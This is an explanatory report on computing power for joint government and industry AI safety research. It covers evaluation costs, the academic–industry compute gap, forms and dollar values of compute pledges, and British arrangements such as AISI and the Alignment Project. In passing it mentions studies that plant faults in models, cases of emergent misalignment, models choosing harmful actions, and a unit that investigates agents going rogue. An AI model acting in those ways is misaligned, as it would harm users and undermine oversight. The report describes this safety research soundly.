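# Dedicated compute for joint government and industry AI safety research, and what it implies for compute governance

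## What is dedicated compute for joint safety research, and why would a government want it?

Dedicated compute for joint safety research is computing power that its owner sets aside for a government body and an AI company to study the risks of AI models together. Compute here means the processing capacity, mostly on specialised chips, that people use to train, run and study those models. Companies own the largest installations, but the public bodies that examine advanced AI, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and a testing centre in the US Commerce Department, need the same kind of capacity for their own work.

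One of AISI's regular tests shows roughly how much compute an evaluation can use. In it, AI agents (models that use software tools over many steps) try to break into The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines on four subnets. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. For its mid-2026 comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A run of that length cost about $85 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so ten would use a billion tokens and cost about $850. Each model also made five attempts at each of 70 shorter tasks.

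Any government can afford $850 without a special arrangement, but AISI repeats such tests across many tasks and models, and other kinds of safety research use far more computing than testing does. Some of that research also depends on things that funding alone does not provide.

### Compute, money and model access

Researchers usually count compute in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip (a graphics processing unit, or GPU) used for one hour. The unit is rough because some chips are faster than others. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) measured how long it takes to train a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, also called its weights. Four Nvidia H100 chips would need 69 days, and four of the older A100s would need 170. The amount of computing in a promise of a million GPU-hours therefore depends heavily on the chip.

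Dedicated compute is compute that its owner reserves for a stated purpose, so it can't be used for other work. Without it, teams have to queue for shared machines. Academic researchers told Khandelwal and colleagues that they waited two to three days for a chip on their universities' machines, and longer before conference deadlines. Such waits would make it hard for a government team to plan tests that it has to finish before a model's release date.

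Research is joint when a government body and a company share its questions, staff, models or results. Safety research, which includes testing AI systems, is meant to make them less likely to cause harm, while capability research is meant to make them more capable.

Model access is permission to test or study a company's model, and it comes separately from the chips. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes, for instance, how Anthropic gave AISI two successive versions of its model Mythos Preview to evaluate. We can't infer from that access who supplied or paid for the processing.

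A team can have compute, money or model access and still lack the other two. Most of the academics in the 2024 survey had some chips on site but no money to rent more. A well-funded team may find every suitable machine already booked. Anyone can download the weights of an open model such as GLM-5.2, but they can't run a large one without a machine that can hold it. A ministry with its own supercomputer still cannot examine the inside of a closed model, because the developer keeps the weights private and lets outsiders use the model only through an interface it controls.

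### What each kind of research needs

Testing a finished model is the least demanding kind of work. The evaluator sends tasks over a network, pays by the token, and never handles the chips. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI points out that the expense comes from the number of tasks and repeats.

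Cutting runs short saves money but can make a model look less capable than it is. In the same study, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the institute raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success also rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds five points, another twenty points take four doublings, or sixteen times the tokens. An evaluator who stops early may therefore take a low score as evidence that the model is harmless.

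It is less clear how far this holds outside cybersecurity. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, ran six models on 398 tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, ten times per task, for a total of nearly 24,000 runs. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the token limit from one million to ten million added an average of 11.7 percentage points, though the gain varied widely between models and the sample held only twelve problems. On a medical benchmark and one of the two software benchmarks, higher limits added about 0.3 points. By contrast, all ten models AISI tested on short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. The case for expensive testing is therefore strongest in cybersecurity, where governments have an obvious interest in the results.

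The next step up is retraining, in which researchers train an existing model further, often to plant a fault on purpose and see what removes it. They need the model's weights or a developer willing to do the training. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) studies one such fault, in which further training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. The experiments each ran on a single A100 or the smaller A40 and took about 1,000 GPU-hours in total, excluding preliminary work. By the paper's estimate, 100 short retraining runs on a seven-billion-parameter model would take around 80 GPU-hours.

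Those are small models, and larger ones take more compute. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained each faulty model of 7 to 20 billion parameters five times, from different random starting points, but trained those of 70 billion parameters only once, citing compute constraints. Repeated runs show how much of a result is due to chance. Without them, it is unclear how much chance affected the results for the models closest in size to those people actually use.

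Researchers also need a model's weights to examine its internals, because they read its activations, the numbers it computes on its way to an answer. AISI notes that some of its Model Transparency team's work depends on open models for this reason. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), a study of techniques that turn activations into ordinary language, reports using at least 2,996 GPU-hours on A100s and the newer GH200s, and probably far more.

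A company can work at a larger scale. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools for looking inside its open Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. To make the tools, the company stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total. The announcement does not include the number of GPU-hours used, but most university groups could not store that much data.

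Training from scratch takes the most compute, but some questions can't be answered any other way. To learn whether something in a model's training data caused its behaviour, a researcher has to train one model with that material and another without it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this for knowledge of biological weapons. The team, from AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, removed texts on hazardous biology from the training data and trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The filtered models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge. One full pass of the filter took 80 H100s about a day and a half, or close to 2,900 GPU-hours, not counting the training of the models. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached a modest score on a biology test,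 and kept the rest of their compute for experiments with the filter.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models behave badly partly because they are trained on so much text about badly behaved AI. Its models also had 6.9 billion parameters, and each full training run took about 20,000 H100-hours. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, roughly 1% of the training text, cut the share of test questions on which the model chose the harmful action from 45% to 9%. One of the six authors works at AISI. The team avoided most of the compute for its comparison model by starting from a model that O'Brien and colleagues had published.

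A model of 6.9 billion parameters is small by today's standards, and neither study can show that its result holds for the models that companies sell. Checking would require repeating the experiment on a larger model, and no outside team has reported a budget for an experiment of that size.

### The gap between companies and outside researchers

In Khandelwal and colleagues' April 2024 survey, the typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, for days rather than weeks, and 85% had no budget for renting cloud computing. Only a tenth had any access to H100s, the newest chips the survey listed. Forty-one percent said their institution's cluster could not link several machines for one job, which rules out large models no matter how long a researcher can wait.

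The survey is a weak basis for a precise figure. It had 50 respondents from 35 institutions, recruited by word of mouth and social media, and around 60% of them were doctoral students. It is also more than two years old, but *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relies on it for its account of academic computing. The paper adds that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI identified none from a university.

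Dividing the budgets above by four chips gives a sense of what such a researcher can attempt.

| Work | Reported compute | Time on four chips of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Defences against a planted fault (*In-Training Defenses*) | about 1,000 GPU-hours | 10 days |
| One pass of a training-data filter (O'Brien and colleagues) | about 2,900 GPU-hours | 30 days |
| Putting activations into words (*Do Activation Verbalization Methods*) | at least 2,996 GPU-hours | 31 days |
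| One model of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch (Tice and colleagues) | about 20,000 GPU-hours | 7 months |

Someone with patience could do the first, but the last is infeasible because an experiment of this kind needs several such runs.

The AI companies' data centres are at the other end of the scale. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest, Amazon and Anthropic's site at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in November 2026. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The figure is also a measure of capacity, so the site may run below full power and can split its chips among many jobs.

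Epoch AI also measures data centres in H100 equivalents, which are easier to compare with four GPUs than megawatts are. By its count, New Carlisle already had the computing power of 300,000 H100s in June 2025, and the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At its June 2025 size, New Carlisle could supply the 20,000 GPU-hours for one of Tice and colleagues' runs in four minutes. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 13 large American data centres together held the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s, out of roughly 15 million delivered worldwide.

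A government institute has access to more compute than a doctoral student. AISI has taken part in research that used 80 H100s at once. The survey describes universities, where such institutes find many of their partners. The gap between the institutes themselves and the companies is narrower, but still very wide.

### Should companies share, or should governments buy?

Compute governance means using control over computing power, or knowledge of it, to steer how AI is developed. It is possible because chips are concentrated in a few hands. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divides the uses of compute governance into visibility, allocation and enforcement. Setting compute aside for safety research is an example of allocation.

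Companies own the chips and decide what runs on them, but if one of their models helps a criminal break into a hospital's network, the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision to build it. The first argument for sharing compute is that it seems fair for those who create the risk to give up some capacity so that somebody answerable to the public can study it. This argument doesn't require the contribution to be compute, though, since a tax that paid for public machines would be just as fair.

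A second argument is practical, and I think harder to get around.

The developer of a closed model controls where its weights are kept, so anyone who wants to examine the model's internals or retrain it must work on the developer's machines or on machines the developer trusts with the weights. Compute for this research therefore has to come with model access, which only the developer can provide.

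Governments could buy their own chips instead of sharing compute. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) argued that a publicly funded centre can serve one project after another and give every researcher the same access, whereas money spent on rented computing is gone. The prices that Khandelwal and colleagues collected also favour buying. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to own, against about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. The comparison probably understates the cost of owning somewhat, since eight chips at $19,000 each already come to $152,000, which leaves little for electricity and staff. It also assumes that the owner keeps the machine busy and still wants it in year five.

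Even renting is affordable for a state. Amazon's price works out to just under $2 per chip-hour. At twice that rate, to allow for a newer chip, one of the 20,000 chip-hour runs by Tice and colleagues would cost about $75,000. So a government has little financial reason to depend on a company's generosity for research on open models of this size.

Owning chips helps a government less with research on closed models and with experiments near the size of the companies' own. A public machine would not give it access to the weights of Mythos Preview, and no budget in the studies above is close to the cost of training a model of that class. A government that also wants to do this work has reason to negotiate with the companies for it, and to buy chips for research on open models and smaller experiments.

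## In what forms is compute handed over, and what is a pledge worth?

Safety researchers get compute in five main forms. A public body can reserve time for them on a machine it owns. A company can issue cloud credits, which are prepaid vouchers for renting machines in a data centre, or model credits, which pay only for the use of its own AI models. An intermediary such as a charity can run a cluster (a group of linked machines) and lend it out. An AI developer can let outsiders work on its cluster.

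| | Public machine | Cloud credits | Model credits | Intermediary's cluster | Developer's cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips | A state or university | The cloud company | The developer or its cloud supplier | The intermediary or its cloud supplier | The developer or its cloud supplier |
| Who schedules the work | The machine's operator | The user, if a machine is free | The developer | The intermediary | The developer |
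| Who can see the workloads | The operator | The cloud company sees usage; its view of the data depends on the contract | The developer, though it may agree not to store them | The intermediary, and its cloud supplier to some extent | The developer |
| Where model weights sit | On the public machine | In the user's cloud account | With the developer | On the cluster | With the developer |
| What the user can run | Open models, and closed ones that a developer installs | Open models and the user's own code | The developer's models, through its interface | Projects that the intermediary approves | Whatever the agreement allows, including closed models |
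| How it ends | The allocation runs out | The user spends the credits or they expire | The credits run out or the developer retires the model | The project ends or fails a review | The agreement ends or the developer withdraws access |

### Time on a public machine

The owner of a public machine decides what share of its capacity to set aside, and for whom. Researchers apply, reviewers choose among the proposals, and each successful team gets an allocation of GPU-hours. Scheduling software then queues the team's jobs and deducts the hours they use from the allocation.

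According to CBS News' *Georgia Tech's new AI supercomputer could help advance medicine, robotics and energy*, the US National Science Foundation put $20 million into Nexus, a new supercomputer at Georgia Tech in Atlanta, and researchers across the country can compete for at least 90% of its capacity through peer review. That share is open to science and engineering in general, but a government could reserve part of a machine for safety research in the same way.

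Most of the models on such machines are open. Argonne National Laboratory, which belongs to the US Department of Energy, runs Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models for researchers on its own computers. MeriTalk's *DOE’s Argonne Lab Debuts AI Inference Service for Researchers* reports that the laboratory contrasts them with company-managed models, which may change without notice. A model that stays the same is an advantage for safety research, because nobody can repeat a test on a model that its developer has since altered.

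Developers sometimes put the weights of closed models on government machines too. In early 2025 OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to install its o1 model, or a related one, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* lists intended uses including protecting the power grid, studying disease and securing nuclear materials. Hosting the weights doesn't by itself give the state permission to inspect or retrain the model, so safety researchers would have to negotiate for that separately.

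Public ownership can also be partial. Argonne is planning a centre with 100,000 GPUs, which needs at least $6 billion in the first 18 months, and expects private investors to finance much of it. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that the laboratory has asked organisations how they might use, co-fund or reserve capacity there. If investors end up owning the chips, the security of any share for public research will depend on the contract.

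### Cloud credits and model credits

With cloud credits, the provider adds a balance to the researcher's account. The researcher rents a machine, copies the code and the model's weights onto it, and runs the experiment, while the provider deducts the price of each hour. The researcher can retrain the model and work on its internals if the weights are available. The balance can't pay for salaries or for machines elsewhere.

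A credit covers the price of a machine but does not guarantee that one is available. In early 2026 every type of GPU was sold out for on-demand rental (renting by the hour without a prior booking), according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, so a researcher with credits could have been unable to use them. Credits become dedicated compute only if the provider also reserves machines, as Amazon's cloud business does with its Capacity Blocks. Customers pay for these in advance, and IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), in an October 2026 update, lists them at $5.97 per H100-hour.

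Credits for individual safety researchers tend to be small. The grants directory Granted AI gives a past range of $5,000 to somewhat over $100,000, but this is a rough guide at best because it combines several companies' programmes. At Amazon's price for reserved blocks, $100,000 buys about 16,750 GPU-hours, fewer than the roughly 20,000 that one of the training runs by Tice and colleagues needed.

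With model credits, by contrast, the researcher doesn't rent a machine. The developer runs the model on hardware it controls and deducts the price of the tokens used. Anthropic gives scientists free credits for its Claude models, and its *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) names 20 partner organisations. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers compensation to all its outside safety assessors, though some decline it. The compensation can be direct payment, credits or both, and OpenAI says that payment never depends on the results.

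These credits suit testing finished models but don't give access to activations or weights. The developer also receives every prompt, which could be a problem for a government whose test questions are sensitive. "Zero data retention", under which the developer does not store the exchanges, partly addresses this, and OpenAI says it has provided it to assessors who needed it.

### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

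The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, lends a cluster to safety researchers free of charge. According to CAIS, the chips were in Oracle's cloud in 2025, so CAIS scheduled work on machines that Oracle hosted. CAIS's *Compute Cluster* listed 256 A100 GPUs in September 2025, but by November 2026 CAIS listed only 80.

To use the CAIS cluster, a lead researcher submits a project for approval and can add up to four collaborators, or more with permission. Access lasts for one or two periods of four months. CAIS reviews projects in February, June and October, after the deadlines of the main machine-learning conferences, and researchers who don't report on their progress lose access. CAIS's *New Project Approval Form* doesn't limit the GPU-hours an approved project can use, but it limits each job to 48 hours unless staff waive the limit. The scheduling program, SLURM, gives lower priority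 to jobs that need many GPUs, and reserving GPUs may be impossible before conference deadlines.

The same form defines safety research unusually clearly. It excludes work that improves a model's general capabilities, and also work that makes a model safer only by making it more capable. CAIS can suspend anyone who uses the cluster for something else. Enforcing this depends on CAIS being able to find out what people are running, which is easier with a few dozen known teams than with thousands of customers.

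Eighty chips running all year supply about 700,000 GPU-hours. At the ratio of A100 to H100 training times that Khandelwal and colleagues measured, one training run by Tice and colleagues would occupy the whole cluster for nearly 26 days, so the cluster is better suited to retraining smaller models and examining their internals.

The CAIS cluster has also been hard to get into. In April 2025 CAIS was taking no applications and intended it mainly for professors. By September it accepted new outside applicants only if they held a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. An intermediary like CAIS can spare researchers from dealing directly with an AI company, but the researchers then depend on the intermediary's budget and admissions decisions. For work on a closed model, the developer would also have to trust the intermediary and its cloud host with the weights.

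### Capacity on a developer's own cluster

The obvious place to run large experiments on closed models is the developer's own cluster. The developer would give the outside team accounts, reserve a number of chips, and give the team's jobs priority over its own on those chips. The model weights would stay where they were. The developer's staff would still administer the machines, so they could see what the team ran and cut off its access.

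OpenAI's release of its open GPT-OSS models shows what happens without such an arrangement. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make the models through further training. Few outside groups had the infrastructure for such large experiments, so OpenAI ran them itself and asked outside experts to review its methods and results. The reviewers' comments led to changes in the final training process, but the reviewers couldn't run experiments of their own.

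In November 2026 OpenAI came closer to providing this kind of capacity when it signed agreements with four private organisations that evaluate or study AI models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. Apollo has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's promise to give the team "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing". The quoted passage does not specify a number of chips or GPU-hours, so it is unclear how large an experiment Apollo could run before OpenAI decided the team had enough compute.

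The terms for METR are vaguer. METR had said that outside experimenters should ideally have access to a developer's code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI agreed to provide "resources" without defining them. METR has a closer arrangement with Anthropic. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. "Hardware" could mean little more than laptops, and the article gives no amount of compute.

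Government institutes also have research agreements with developers. Google DeepMind (2025) extended its partnership with AISI from testing to broader research, with shared access to its models, data and ideas. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that the US institute had signed research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. After it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and searched it for security flaws with OpenAI. In October 2026 OpenAI also agreed to study AI safety with NASK, a Polish national research institute. Reuters' *OpenAI and Poland NASK collaborate on AI safety research* mentions ways of evaluating models and strengthening safeguards, but doesn't mention compute.

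As of November 2026, no published agreement appears to reserve a stated amount of a developer's own cluster for joint work with a government institute, though an unpublished one may exist. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites the closest equivalent in the policy literature, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a minimum share of compute for safety research.

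Difficulty in drafting such a contract probably doesn't explain this absence. In May 2026 OpenAI began selling large customers guaranteed capacity for one to three years, with bigger discounts for bigger commitments, as the Romanian outlet Mediafax's *„Războiul” din inteligența artificială se mută în infrastructură* reports. A developer that can promise capacity to a paying business could make the same promise to a public institute. A security review would probably take longer for the institute, which would want to do more than send prompts. The developer would also give up more if the institute's experiments displaced its own.

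### Turning dollars into GPU-hours

Companies often announce donated compute in dollars. The chipmaker Nvidia, for example, pledged $50 million a year for five years to British safety research, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). To find how much computing that represents, we have to divide it by a price per unit of compute.

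At an illustrative $2.50 per GPU-hour, the calculation is:

- $50,000,000 ÷ $2.50 = 20,000,000 GPU-hours a year
- 365 days × 24 hours = 8,760 hours in a year
- 20,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 2,280 chips running all year

Twenty million H100 GPU-hours would cover about 1,000 training runs like those Tice and colleagues did. The New Carlisle data centre, at the size Epoch AI estimated for June 2025, could supply that many GPU-hours in under three days.

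The result depends heavily on which price is used. For a pledge that runs for years, the best comparison is a long rental contract. SemiAnalysis put the price of a one-year H100 contract at $2.35 per GPU-hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 the previous October. At $2.35, $50 million buys about 21.3 million GPU-hours, slightly more than in the example. Hourly rentals usually cost more. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, cites a market median of about $3.39, while GPUPriceBook's *Cheapest H100 rental in 2026* (2026) lists Microsoft's Azure cloud at about $12.29.

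| Price per H100-hour | Type of price | GPU-hours for $50 million | Chips running all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | One-year contract, October 2025 (SemiAnalysis) | 29.4 million | 3,360 |
| $2.35 | One-year contract, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | 21.3 million | 2,430 |
| $2.50 | Illustrative | 20.0 million | 2,280 |
| $3.39 | Market median, 2026 (Narahari) | 14.7 million | 1,680 |
| $5.97 | Reserved Amazon block, October 2026 (IntuitionLabs) | 8.4 million | 960 |
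| $12.29 | Azure hourly price, June 2026 (GPUPriceBook) | 4.1 million | 460 |

The same $50 million can thus mean 460 chips or more than 3,000. Some of these prices come from firms that rent out chips or advise people who do. The prices also cover different products. The large cloud companies, for instance, sell H100s in machines of eight and include processors, memory and support. A donor rarely has to say which price it used, and that choice affects the number of chips more than any likely error in the prices.

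### Why the headline value misleads

If a cloud company values its gift at the Azure price, $50 million comes to about 4.1 million GPU-hours. The recipient could have rented that many hours on a one-year contract for about $9.6 million, which is closer to what the gift is worth to them.

The donor's own cost may be lower still. An H100 costs between $25,000 and $35,000, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026). A $30,000 chip that runs constantly for four years costs about 86 cents an hour. If we assume the server, electricity, building and staff cost as much again, the donor pays about $1.71 an hour, or $7 million for the whole gift. A chipmaker would pay less than the retail price for its own chips.

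Donating compute can still be expensive for the donor. During a shortage, a company that gives away 4.1 million GPU-hours loses the rent another customer would have paid, about $9.6 million at the March contract price. If the chips would otherwise have stood idle, it loses little beyond the cost of electricity. We therefore can't judge how generous a pledge is from its announced dollar value without knowing what the company would otherwise have done with the chips.

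Compute prices can also rise or fall during the life of a pledge. The price of the one-year contracts that SemiAnalysis tracks rose by almost 40% in five months, although GPUPriceBook wrote in June 2026 that rental prices had fallen sharply. Both can be right, since GPUPriceBook looks for the cheapest hourly offers and SemiAnalysis follows longer commitments.

Who gains from a price change depends on how the donor converts dollars into hours. If the donor charges the current market price and that price doubles from $2.50 to $5, the recipient's $50 million buys 10 million GPU-hours instead of 20 million. If the donor fixes the rate at $2.50 and the market price halves, the recipient still gets 20 million hours, but could have rented them elsewhere for $25 million. If a five-year pledge doesn't specify the method, researchers can't plan for its later years.

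The value of a pledge also depends on the chip generation. Based on Khandelwal and colleagues' training times, 20 million GPU-hours on A100s are equivalent to only about 8 million on H100s. The price gap between generations also changes, as the investor Tunguz found when he compared hourly prices for Nvidia's H200 and its successor, the B200. The B200 cost more when it came to market in September 2025, but by November the difference had shrunk to $0.28 an hour. It later widened to $1.80. A donor that promises a fixed number of today's chips may be providing outdated ones by the fifth year.

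An expiry date can reduce the value of a pledge even if the price of compute stays the same. Research projects need time to hire staff, get approval and write code, and may then need many chips at once. Suppose a team has $50 million in credits that expire after a year. At $2.50 per chip-hour, it could use them all by running about 2,280 chips all year. If it spends nothing in the first six months, it needs about 4,570 chips for the rest of the year. If the provider can't supply that many, or the team can't use them well, the unspent credits expire. Credits that carry over from year to year are therefore worth more than the same sum with an annual deadline.

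Model credits are the hardest to value. AISI paid $85 for a long run of its network attack test, and at that price $50 million would pay for about 588,000 runs. An institute wouldn't need that many runs of one test on one company's models, and it couldn't use the leftover credits to test a competitor's model, retrain an open one or examine a model's internals. The developer also sets the price per token and keeps its own costs private, so an outsider can't convert the credits into GPU-hours.

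Donors can avoid much of this by stating the amount of computing directly. Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, awards researchers up to 64 GPUs for up to 30 days, according to *Kempner Institute announces 2026 Accelerator Awards request for proposals*. That is at most 46,080 GPU-hours, regardless of rental prices. If the award also specified the chip model, applicants would know almost exactly which experiments it could support.

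## What has Britain arranged?

Britain supports safety research with public supercomputers, grants and compute donated by companies. AISI can use the AI Research Resource, the state's pool of AI supercomputers, and it has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. Its Alignment Project passes money and cloud credits on to outside researchers. In October 2026 Nvidia promised compute to British researchers, and OpenAI and Anthropic promised credits to a new AI Biosecurity Lab. None of these companies appears to have promised AISI a stated amount of compute for its own staff.

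| Arrangement | Who receives the support | What they get | Published value of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Research Resource | Researchers and smaller companies in Britain, and AISI | Free time on public supercomputers | No figure for AISI's share |
| Alignment Project | Universities, nonprofits and companies in any country | Grants, credits and advice from AISI staff | Up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits |
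| Google DeepMind agreement | AISI | Models, data, ideas and joint research | No compute mentioned |
| Nvidia donation | British researchers, including groups at three universities | Time on British cloud companies' machines | $250 million over five years |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | A new nonprofit that the government is setting up | Credits, model access and technical help | Up to £200 million, which includes other support |

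### The AI Research Resource

Researchers, small firms and start-ups in Britain can use the AI Research Resource for free. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* lists two machines, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Zenith at the University of Cambridge. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, whose GPUs are from the same generation as the H100. Cambridge's earlier machine, Dawn, has 1,024 Intel GPUs, according to the University of Cambridge's *Access to Dawn*. Zenith appears to result from a £36 million upgrade, which Computer Weekly expected to make the Cambridge system six times as powerful.

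If every chip in Isambard-AI ran all year, the machine would supply about 47.7 million GPU-hours, enough for more than 2,000 training runs like those of Tice and colleagues. The real figure is lower because operators stop the machine for maintenance and queued jobs rarely fill every chip. The New Carlisle data centre, at the size Epoch AI estimated for June 2025, could supply 47.7 million GPU-hours in under a week.

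The government plans to close some of this gap. DSIT (2026), the science and technology department to which AISI belongs, has committed over £1 billion to make the resource at least twenty times larger by 2030. This will include a £750 million supercomputer that should start running that year. Of that £750 million, £400 million is for specialised chips, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*.

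Ministers announced the twentyfold target in January 2025, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, which gave them about five years to meet it. At the pace Epoch AI measured, the largest private data centre would grow twentyfold in about two and a half years. If that pace holds, the public machines will fall further behind even with the target met.

In its long-term plan for public computing, published in July 2025, the government promised allocations for AISI and for the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. The trade association techUK welcomed the plan but asked for more detail about how the allocations would work. There appears to be no published figure for AISI's share. One percent of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity would be about 477,000 GPU-hours, enough for nearly 24 runs like those by Tice and colleagues, and ten percent would be enough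 for almost 240. It is also unclear whether AISI's jobs can get priority when a model is about to be released.

In its introduction, the government's *UK Compute Roadmap* justifies public compute by its value to science, industrial competitiveness and "sovereign capability". Safety researchers therefore have to share the machines with people working towards other national goals, many of whom want a great deal of compute.

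Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that start-ups submitted over 200 applications in three months, requesting more than 67 million GPU-hours in total. Isambard-AI would need about 17 months to supply that much, even with no other users. The average request was for around 335,000 GPU-hours. Applicants have little reason to ask for less when the compute is free, so they probably need less than they requested.

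Sovereign AI responded by doubling the compute available to the start-ups it supports. It did not give the size of their allocation before or after the change, or say whether the extra hours would come from new machines or from other users. If they came from other users, academic safety researchers could wait longer for time on the same machines. AISI's own work would be less at risk of delay, provided that its allocation is truly reserved.

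The University of Bristol argues for public compute by citing a recent case in which British firms had begun to build on an advanced AI model, then lost access overnight because of a decision in another country. Public compute protects against only part of this risk, since a foreign company or government could still cut off access to a closed model.

### AISI's own budget

AISI can also pay for compute itself. In October 2026 the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says is for research, testing new AI systems and developing technical standards. The Treasury did not say how many years the money has to last or how much of it is for compute, so we can't tell how much more compute AISI will be able to afford each year.

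AISI was already well funded compared with its counterparts abroad. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, calls it the best-funded government agency focused on regularly evaluating the most advanced models. Much of the new money will probably go on salaries, because AISI has to compete with AI companies for technical staff. It has recruited more than 100 of them, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

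But even a tenth of the £120 million would buy a lot of computing. That is about $16 million at the exchange rate in CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. At the one-year contract price that SemiAnalysis reported for March 2026, it would rent about 6.8 million H100-hours, enough for roughly 340 runs like those of Tice and colleagues. AISI could choose the supplier and the experiments without a donor's approval.

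The same Budget created another public body, the National Agentic Security Unit. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), the government will spend £40 million on the unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. It may need compute and access to models, because investigators may have to run the same model again under the same conditions to find out why an agent misbehaved. It is unclear whether the unit will have its own machines or borrow AISI's.

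### The Alignment Project

Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems act as people intend and stay under human control. AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund such research outside government. Universities, nonprofits and companies in any country can apply. The AI Research Resource could not serve all of them, because Cambridge's rules for Dawn require every project to take place in the UK.

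The project began with over £15 million. Its first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business (AWS), Anthropic and two British public research funders. In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and several smaller funders joined them, and the total rose to £27 million. OpenAI accounts for £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. DSIT did not state Microsoft's contribution or specify whether OpenAI is giving cash, credits or a mixture.

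Most grants are between £50,000 and £1 million. Researchers can spend the money on salaries and other costs, and they may also receive compute credits. An AISI researcher advises each team and discusses ideas with it. Private investors may also fund projects with commercial potential. AISI decides the mix of support for each team based on the team's existing equipment and plans.

#### Who supplies the compute

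Most of the compute appears to come from Amazon. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised up to £5 million in AWS cloud credits, and AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* names AWS as the only supplier. However, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* also mentions compute from Anthropic.

AISI's *The Alignment Project* now offers grantees cloud credits and "API credits", meaning model credits. AISI does not say who supplies the API credits, but it could be Anthropic or OpenAI, which both back the project.

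The government calls the AWS credits "dedicated" but does not mention reserved machines, so the word seems to mean only that Amazon has set the credits aside for the project.

AISI has not published how many credits it has handed out. The projects need very different amounts of computing, so an equal split would make little sense, but dividing the full £5 million equally among 60 projects would give each about £83,000. At Amazon's price for reserved H100s, that would buy slightly less computing than Tice and colleagues used for one run.

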